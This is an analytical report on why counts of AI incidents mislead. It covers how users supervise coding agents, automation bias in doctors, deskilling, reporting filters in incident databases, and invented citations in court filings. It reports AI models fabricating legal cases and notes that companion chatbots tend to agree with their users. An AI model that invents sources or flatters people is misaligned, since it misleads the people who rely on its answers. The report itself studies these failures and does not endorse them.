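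Wider evidence supports this but is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers using partial automation were more likely to look away from the road and to do things besides driving. But many individual studies found no difference. One, by Naujoks and colleagues, found no overall effect among 32 drivers, though those with prior experience of partial automation did more things besides driving while using it. Experienced drivers may differ from novices in other ways, so following the same people for a month gives stronger evidence, even with small groups.

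Attention is also hard to measure from the car's records. IIHS reports that many drivers using Tesla's Autopilot quickly learned the timing of its attention reminders. A driver who nudges the wheel whenever a reminder is due looks attentive in the log, whatever they were doing in between.

### How people supervise coding agents

The largest dataset on how people check AI agents comes from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

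Experienced users interrupted Claude more often than newer users, the opposite of what complacency alone would predict. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's request and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

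That is plausible, but other explanations, such as self-selection, also fit the figures. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Suppose 80% of new users are casual and auto-approve 15% of their sessions, while the other 20% are enthusiasts who auto-approve 45%. The average for new users is then 21%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 45%. The curve would look much like Anthropic's even if nobody changed their behaviour. Anthropic could test this by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

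The default setting is another possible explanation. Because the tool starts with manual approval, someone who would have preferred auto-approval from the start counts as a cautious new user until they change the setting. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

The growing user base distorts trends over time more than comparisons by experience. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If experienced users auto-approve 40% of sessions and newcomers 20%, and newcomers' share of sessions rises from half to three quarters, the overall rate falls from 30% to 25% even though no one has become more careful. Comparing people at the same number of sessions avoids most of this problem, but everyone with 750 sessions must have joined early, and early adopters may differ from later users.

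Auto-approval and interruptions rose together, so experienced users probably hadn't simply stopped paying attention. But they didn't necessarily catch as many mistakes as before, because users also interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help. If those proportions apply to experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in only about 3% of turns. Calculating a catch rate would also require a count of the mistakes users missed.

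People who approve each action aren't necessarily checking it carefully either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high rate alone is weak evidence of careless checking, because most of the actions may have been harmless. A later company test with planted dangerous commands measures more directly how many of them people catch.

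The agent's longest turns also suggest growing reliance. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Because it rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, Anthropic suggested that trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. But such long turns are a very small fraction of use, and the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

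As noted earlier, people were also less involved in complex tasks, with a part in 67% of actions against 87% on the simplest. These figures come from data on companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic gives two likely reasons for the difference. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. The second reason is a guess, because Anthropic couldn't see how experienced those users were.

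Claude labelled whether a person was involved. When Anthropic checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled nobody as involved, but it sometimes labelled a person as involved when nobody was. The true share of unsupervised actions is therefore probably higher than measured in both groups. However, some customers may review an agent's work afterwards in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

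A missed mistake does less damage if someone can undo it. Only 0.8% of the actions in these data appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software is also easier to check than most work. Anthropic expects that people in other fields may be slower to move away from approving each step, since checking an agent's output there can take as much expertise as producing it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default on most plans. Later figures for the share of actions that people approve themselves won't be comparable with earlier ones, because the new default will change that share even if nobody's opinion of the agent has changed.

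### Doctors and wrong advice

In medicine, checking an AI's answer often means repeating the diagnosis. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which clinicians fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them to.

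Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission in an experiment with 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest estimate available. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

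| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The exact percentages don't transfer to a hospital, because the study used no real AI system and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. If errors are much rarer in practice, the research on rare targets suggests doctors might catch an even smaller share of them. But doctors may take more care when a patient's health depends on the result.

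A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), tested advice from a language model. It randomly assigned 44 doctors to two groups, and each doctor worked through six written cases. One group received advice without errors and scored 85% on average. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73%. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered the second group's score on the other three by about 23 percentage points. All of the doctors had been trained to use AI, so training evidently doesn't remove the problem.

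*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below what they achieved unaided. The participants failed to catch the AI's mistakes and, as a result, made errors they would have avoided on their own.

Doctors also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself.

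Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison pooled all consultations, so it could have missed doctors who accepted the chatbot's advice in the few cases where it was wrong.

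### Loss of skill

A person who wants to check a tool's work may no longer be able to. The catch rate depends both on how often people examine the output and on how well they recognise errors when they do:

c = a × s

A person catches a × s of a tool's failures, where a is the share of failures they examine and s is the share of those they recognise as wrong. Someone who examines 80% of failures and recognises 90% of those catches 72%. Suppose that after a year of relying on the tool, they examine only 60% and, being out of practice, recognise 75% of those. They now catch 45%, and the share they miss has almost doubled, from 28% to 55%.

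A frightening incident can restore attention within a day, but skill takes longer to rebuild. If this person goes back to examining 80% of failures, they will still catch only 60%. A period of heavy reliance can therefore keep the incident rate high even after users have become careful again.

The most direct field evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, used records from four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

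Before doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference remained significant after statistical adjustment, but the doctors had not been assigned at random to use AI, and the patients examined without it may have differed between the two periods. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed.

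Three months also seems a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, which would be a change in a more than in s. A doctor could probably correct a habit much faster than a loss of ability, but the result is the same for a patient examined in the meantime.

Whatever the cause, the study shows how reliance can distort a comparison between a tool and people working without it. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. That is 13% higher than their 22.4% rate without AI in the same period, but 11% lower than their 28.4% rate before AI was introduced. The AI looks helpful or harmful depending on which baseline the hospital chooses. Because different patients received each kind of examination, neither comparison gives a reliable estimate of the AI's effect.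 Randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing skills by relying on language models is a bigger problem than getting slower at mental arithmetic by relying on calculators. Slower arithmetic is arguably acceptable, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models are not yet reliably correct, and the abilities at risk include critical reasoning and judgment, which people need to evaluate a model's answers.

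The harm from lost skill can also be counted in the wrong statistics. If a hospital's AI system goes down for a week and doctors who have come to depend on it miss more cancers, the hospital will probably record those misses as human error. This would make people working without AI look less safe, and the AI look better by comparison. A fair baseline has to come from before the tool was introduced or from people who have kept working without it, who become harder to find as the tool spreads.

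## Which failures are noticed and reported

If a hospital records an AI system's mistake as human error, the mistake never reaches the AI statistics. Most harmful failures probably drop out somewhere on the way to a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe that path as a funnel with six filters:

- **Detection:** the harm occurs and someone could detect it.
- **Attribution:** someone recognises it as an AI failure.
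- **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
- **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The reporting rate q is the share of harmful failures that pass all six filters. Because the shares passing each filter multiply, small changes at each one have a large effect on q. If half of the failures pass each filter, 1.6% reach the database. If 60% pass each one, 4.7% do, and the count triples without any change in harm.

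### How reliance affects each filter

People who don't check a tool's output let more failures through, and they are also less likely to find out about them later. Suppose a tool fails 1,000 times. Careful users stop 800 of the failures and eventually discover half of the other 200, so they could report 100 cases. Less careful users stop 400 and discover 15% of the other 600, so they could report 90. Harm triples, but the number of reportable cases falls by a tenth. The earlier worked examples kept q constant, which is too simple if users are the only people who might notice a failure.

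Whether people attribute a failure to an AI tool depends on what they believe about the tool. A programmer who accepted AI-written code six months ago may remember it as their own work and blame themselves for the bug. Someone who distrusts the tool may blame it for an error caused by the data they supplied.

Users' expectations also affect which failures are reported. A user who expects errors corrects a wrong answer and moves on, as most people do with a bad autocorrect suggestion. Someone who trusted the tool and was harmed as a result has more reason to complain, unless complaining would be embarrassing. For example, a professional whose job was to check the output may prefer to say nothing.

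Whether a failure enters an incident database usually depends on news coverage. A wrong answer from a trusted hospital system might make the news even if the same answer from a chatbot that everyone considers unreliable wouldn't. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to reach a database are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to complain. As an example of an incident unlikely to be recorded, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

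Growing reliance can therefore lower the reporting rate for everyday errors while raising it for spectacular ones. Users' behaviour affects the scope filter less, because editors define what counts as an incident. However, a definition that includes near misses depends on users to report mistakes they have already corrected, which they have little reason to do.

### How the two main databases work

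The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Volunteers send in material, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what counts as a separate incident. 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. Most of them apparently submit articles they happen to come across, though some also run searches and keyword alerts. If a few of the busiest volunteers quit, the number of new incidents recorded could fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

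The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, is larger and more automated. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A news-monitoring platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count a lawsuit filed months after an accident as a second incident. A shocking failure by a popular tool attracts months of coverage, so it is more likely to appear several times.

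Duplicates can greatly exaggerate a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced the rise from almost tenfold to threefold, based on very few cases. Their separate estimate of the number of such conversations, described earlier, rose by only two thirds.

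One argument is that comparing two periods is safer than relying on either period's total, because a stable bias cancels out. A database that records 2% of harm in both years will still give the right ratio between them. But the comparison fails if users change how closely they check. In the example of 1,000 failures, the share of harm that users discovered fell from 50% to 15%, so reported harm would fall slightly while actual harm tripled.

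### What the overreliance labels can show

Ibrahim and colleagues' classification of incidents is the most direct attempt to find reliance in these records. They gave three language models only each incident's title and description, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three labeled it that way. Of the 1,339 incidents, 147 (11%) met this standard.

One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The two sets of labels matched in 78% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.53, which is usually described as moderate agreement (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The researcher disagreed with about 30% of the models' overreliance labels, and the models missed about 30% of the cases the researcher labelled as overreliance.

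The 11% could therefore be far too low. The published statistics fit a sample in which the models wrongly labelled 11 incidents as overreliance, missed another 11 cases, and matched the researcher's labels on 26 cases of overreliance and 52 other incidents. At the same error rates, about 103 of the 147 positive labels would be right and the models would have missed about 208 cases among the remaining 1,192 incidents, for a total of around 310, or 23%. This correction is rough because the researchers say the models had labelled half of the sample positive, while their statistics imply 37%, and because another person might have labelled the cases differently.

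The trend in the overreliance share also depends on how many other incidents the database adds. Suppose it adds 200 incidents one year and 400 the next because scams using faked video have multiplied, and 40 incidents in each year involve overreliance. The overreliance share halves, although people rely on AI exactly as before. The labels also depend on how journalists and editors describe an incident. If "nobody checked" becomes a popular angle, more descriptions will mention it, and the models will label more incidents as overreliance.

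Ibrahim and colleagues claim only to describe a trend, and say that stronger claims would need more human raters and a larger sample. The growth in reported cases can't show whether a typical user has become more or less careful.

### Mandatory reports and company disclosures

Legal duties to report could make the record less dependent on news coverage, but the current rules are narrow. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital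 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*National Law Review*, July 2026).

The American rules are narrower still. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system, and don't require public disclosure. They wouldn't normally cover a patient taking a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. The developer may never hear about such a case, because the harm happens after the conversation ends.

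Companies can also publish the failures they find in their own systems, but a company that looks harder will find more, and one that never looks can report zero. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 harmful conversations a month and the company finds 2% of them, or 200. The company then reduces harmful conversations to 5,000 and builds a detector that finds 30% of them, or 1,500. Its published figure is now 7.5 times as high, even though the number of harmful conversations has halved.

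When a problem is rare, false positives can also distort its measured rate. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1%, two thirds of that figure, even if no conversations contained such signs. OpenAI has acknowledged that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly.

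Disclosures can then raise the count in public databases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many cases of chatbot-related self-harm the AI Incident Database described. The estimate was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's statement. The company's decision to measure the problem and publish the result raised the total more than any change in its chatbot did.

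Researchers can also count failures that users post about on social media. Dividing the count by the number of posts about AI corrects for a general rise in discussion, but not for a change in what people choose to post. Someone who uses an agent 500 times may share one conversation, probably the strangest. If sharing screenshots of misbehaving agents becomes fashionable, the number of failures per post will rise even if the number per use doesn't.

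### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades, because they rely partly on doctors and patients to volunteer reports of side effects. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

The number of reports can also depend on how long a drug has been on the market. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how reports about anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain rose until about the end of a drug's second year and then declined. A likely reason is that doctors watch a new drug closely and later stop reporting reactions they have come to expect. But when Hoffman and colleagues looked for this "Weber effect" in 2014 among 62 drugs that US regulators had approved between 2006 and 2010, most didn't show it.

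Publicity can increase reports of an old drug's side effects. After a safety warning, doctors look for the reaction it describes and report cases they would previously have ignored. Researchers call this notoriety bias. It may make the drug appear to have become more dangerous than its competitors when only the reporting has changed.

AI tools probably have both problems, and they also change more often than drugs do. A drug's chemical composition stays the same for years, so a change in reports usually reflects a change in patients, doctors or publicity. But developers replace AI models every few months, often under the same product name, so the tool may have changed at the same time as the reporting.

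### Fabricated citations in court filings

Court filings provide one of the best records of AI failures because people other than the user check them. If a lawyer cites a case that ChatGPT invented, the opposing lawyer or the judge can look it up, and the court may discuss it in a public decision. The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited invented cases.

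Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began a database of such decisions in April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, and did more than mention the use of AI in passing. This leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge ignored without comment. Other trackers use different rules. For example, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

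The choice of source matters even for a single country. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three US counts from early June 2026. Two came from the commercial legal databases Lexis and Westlaw, which attach a warning to decisions that mention invented citations.

| Source | Federal cases | State cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
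| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are fairly close, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. Hicks explains that federal filings are available through one central system, while the vast majority of US lawsuits go to state courts, whose records are scattered. The true number of state cases could be much higher than any of these counts. Small changes in wording can also disrupt the search. The librarian who wrote the UNC article had an automatic alert for Westlaw's warning, which stopped working when Westlaw rephrased the text.

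It is usually impossible to tell which AI tool produced an invented citation. Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database on 8 May 2026, only four named a tool, and one of those gave it as "Claude or ChatGPT". In 42 of the 50, the use of AI was only implied. Even a complete count of invented citations would therefore be little help in judging whether a particular model had improved.

#### Why cases rose in 2025

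At the end of 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). That is roughly 640 in 2025, compared with about 70 in all previous years.

The number of lawyers using AI grew, but less than ninefold. 8am (2026), a company that sells software to law firms, surveyed 1,300 legal professionals and found that the share using general-purpose AI at work had risen from 31% to 69% in a year. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) dates the survey to September and October 2025. These figures don't measure how much each lawyer uses AI, which may also have grown. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that the share of law-firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025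 to 47% in 2026.

These surveys leave out people without lawyers, who account for most of the cases. Their use of AI may have grown faster than lawyers' use. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

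In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) provide the best evidence on error rates. They gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached to the wrong case. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

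Those are rates per citation, but a court usually writes one decision about a whole document. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13% chance of containing at least one fake citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document. Doubling the number of citations at GPT-4o's rate would raise the chance from 13% to 24%.

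GPT-5.1 arrived too late to cause most of the 2025 decisions, so multiplying the growth in use by the growth in errors does not explain that year's rise. The test also covers only free models, while many lawyers pay for better ones or use specialised legal tools. It does not measure how often people checked the citations. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for not checking carefully. People without lawyers often can't afford the commercial databases that would help them check, and may not know that AI can invent a case.

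Better detection and recording probably explain some of the increase. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, so he could add new decisions as they appeared but had to search for older ones. Some of the cases come from referrals, which publicity would encourage, and he gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months. Judges who had read about invented citations also had more reason to look for them. These effects are hard to separate from those of greater use and less careful checking, but together they make it unlikely that invented citations themselves rose ninefold.

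#### Why cases seem to be falling in 2026

The number of cases has since begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, since a tool that searches real case law is less likely to invent a citation. Liu and colleagues tested no models from 2026, so their results don't rule out a recent improvement.

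However, some of the fall is probably due to delays in finding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had only about 712 of those at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added roughly 230 of them later. More cases from recent quarters will presumably turn up too. An increase of only 23% would bring the third-quarter count up to the current first-quarter count, though the latter may also grow. The fourth quarter is too incomplete to compare with either.

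People may also be checking citations more often. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free citation lookup tool, and in late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the cases they cite exist. Alternatively, judges may have grown used to the problem and stopped writing about minor examples, much as doctors may stop reporting a familiar side effect. Either change would reduce the count even if the models had not improved.

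AI mistakes may also be getting harder to notice. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. Charlotin's database includes false quotations and misrepresented cases, but someone has to read the cited case to find them. If models now make more of these errors and invent fewer cases, the database's count will fall faster than the harm.

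Counts of fake citations could jump again if courts adopt automatic checking. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest screening documents when people file them. In their tests, an AI agent with access to legal databases caught every non-existent citation they planted. A court that introduced such a system would probably find more fakes in the first month, even if the filings were no worse than before.

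Checking every document, or a random sample, measures the trend more reliably than waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that they included 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of these. A yearly audit of a random sample of court filings would show whether invented citations were becoming rarer, no matter how many of them judges chose to write about.

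## Adjusting incident counts for use

The most common way to correct an incident count is to divide it by exposure. In the earlier formula, this gives R/N, which equals f × (1 − c) × q. This removes the effect of growth in use, but the rate still depends on how difficult the tasks are, how carefully people check and what share of harmful failures they report.

For most AI tools, outsiders don't know N either, so they must estimate it from whatever companies publish. Two attempts from 2026 used very different methods.

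### An index of incidents and use

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. No public source covers all AI failures or all AI use, so they compared how fast failures and use were growing instead of estimating an absolute rate. They built an index of each for 2023 to 2025 by setting every component to 1 in 2023 and averaging the components.

The incident index has four ingredients:

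- cases in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or other leading general-purpose AI
- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, the company's own moderation actions, and its reports of suspected child abuse material to the US clearing house for such reports
- Anthropic's disclosures, which combine account bans and reports to the same clearing house
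- 173 lawsuits about such systems

The index of use combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts double because the other measures mostly reflect consumer use.

Incidents grew 3.8-fold in two years while use grew 19-fold, so incidents relative to use fell to about 20% of their 2023 level.

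Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each ingredient in turn, and it ended between 11% and 31% of its starting level. When they left out two ingredients at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception omitted the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only what the two companies had disclosed, and its incident index rose 146-fold. Trout and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the 2023 data, which is reasonable because Anthropic reported no abuse material that year and OpenAI's EU figures start in 2024. But those gaps also mean that the finding depends on the two ingredients that outsiders compiled.

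The exact size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Leaving out one of four equally weighted series can raise an average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03. But leaving out the AI Incident Database raised it to 5.94. The method must therefore be more complicated than the simple average Trout and colleagues describe, perhaps because they had to link the series that lack 2023 figures to the others.

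Trout and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Three yearly figures are too few for a formal test of the trend. The incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked and allegations that courts haven't decided. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about failures in their own operations, and the ratio doesn't measure how severe incidents are. In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that made shared chats discoverable and deleted the links in bulk. These deletions made up over 80% of its moderation actions that year and could have dominated the 2024 figure, so Trout and colleagues excluded them.

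Several of the categories counted have little to do with how often a tool fails. Account bans and reports of abuse material mostly reflect people deliberately misusing it. The lawsuits include copyright claims over training data, which a publisher could bring even if nobody used the tool.

Changes in reporting also distort the news-based count. Public attention to AI increases the number of reported incidents, while familiarity makes each one less newsworthy. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting has a much larger effect, which would exaggerate the fall in incidents per use. Journalists and volunteers also have limited time. If they could record only the same number of incidents every year, a 19-fold increase in use would cut recorded incidents per use by 95%, even if the tools didn't change.

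### What an 80% fall could mean

Trout and colleagues think the decline reflects both better technology and users and businesses learning where AI works reliably. The second explanation is a change in which tasks people use AI for. Changes in checking and reporting could also contribute, and very different combinations of these factors would produce the same 80% fall. Each number in this table of invented cases is the 2025 level divided by the 2023 level.

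| | Failure rate on fixed tasks | Effect of task mix | Share of failures uncaught | Share of harm reported | Reports per use | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tool improves | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Same tool, easier tasks, less reporting | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Much better tool, less checking | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better tool, harder tasks, less checking and reporting | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

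The second case is hard to believe because models have also improved on fixed tests. The choice among the other cases matters a lot because, with use up 19-fold, total harm would have grown about fourfold if only the tool improved, but about 15-fold in the last case.

### Conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues asked a much narrower question, about Americans who talk to chatbots while seeking support over suicide or self-harm. Their estimates, as described earlier, are that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025 and bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million. No company publishes either number, so they calculated the conversations in four steps:

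1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users as 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and drew straight lines between these figures.
2. They scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main services, which fell from about 75% to 60%.
3. They kept the 18% of users who live in the United States. That gave 34 million weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
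4. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure, mentioned earlier, for weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The result is about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 at the end of 2025.

They estimated the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests of how its models handle difficult conversations on these subjects. From the published charts and percentages, they inferred that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. That gives 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 (60% of 4 million). The average share for 2025 is about a third, because use was growing and slightly more than half of the year's conversations took place from August onwards, when the share was lower.

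OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years. The estimated threefold rise in conversations therefore comes entirely from growth in users and leaves out any change in reliance. If people had also become more willing to confide in chatbots, the true rise would be larger. If the share had been 0.10% in 2024, for example, there would have been 2.7 million conversations that year instead of 4 million, and 1.6 million bad responses instead of 2.4 million. Conversations would then have grown 4.5-fold and bad responses 2.5-fold.

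The harm estimate is also based on test results, not observations of harm. It multiplies exposure by a failure rate from a test, so the fall in bad responses from 60% to 33% of conversations reflects OpenAI's test results, weighted by when the conversations took place. An advantage of this method is that a burst of news coverage can't affect the estimate, but it doesn't show what anyone did after reading a response.

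The tests may not match real conversations either. OpenAI chose challenging cases, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. But models can get worse during long conversations, and people who depend heavily on a chatbot may have the longest ones. Other companies' products may behave differently from ChatGPT, especially companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

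Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell. They allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their model gave a 59% probability to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" and 32% to a trend too unclear to classify. They treated the errors in harm and exposure as independent, but an error in the number of users would affect both equally and cancel out when one is divided by the other. The evidence on whether chatbots improved comes almost entirely from the response tests, so the usage figures are not needed to answer that question alone.

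### Which unit to divide by

Users, messages, tokens, spending and tasks are all substitutes for the number of opportunities for harm, and they can grow at very different speeds. Suppose the number of incidents involving a coding assistant doubles in a year while people change how they use it:

| Unit | Growth in the year | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1.5-fold | +33% |
| Users | 2-fold | none |
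| Spending | 3-fold | −33% |
| Messages | 4-fold | −50% |
| Tokens | 20-fold | −90% |

Rates per message and per user can also move in opposite directions in real data. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. But ChatGPT's average weekly users grew only about 2.6-fold, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, so actions and reports per user roughly doubled. The rate per message is a better guide to the quality of the answers, while the rate per user is a better guide to a person's yearly risk. Neither rate can distinguish a change in behaviour from the effect of OpenAI's efforts to find more violations.

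That comparison of actions with messages is the only one Trout and colleagues made within a single company. A fall of 12% in a year is much smaller than the composite index's average fall of 56% a year.

Users are easy to count, but dividing incidents by the number of users doesn't account for heavier use by each person. Dividing by messages does, but a request for a synonym then counts the same as a message that starts an agent on several hours of work.

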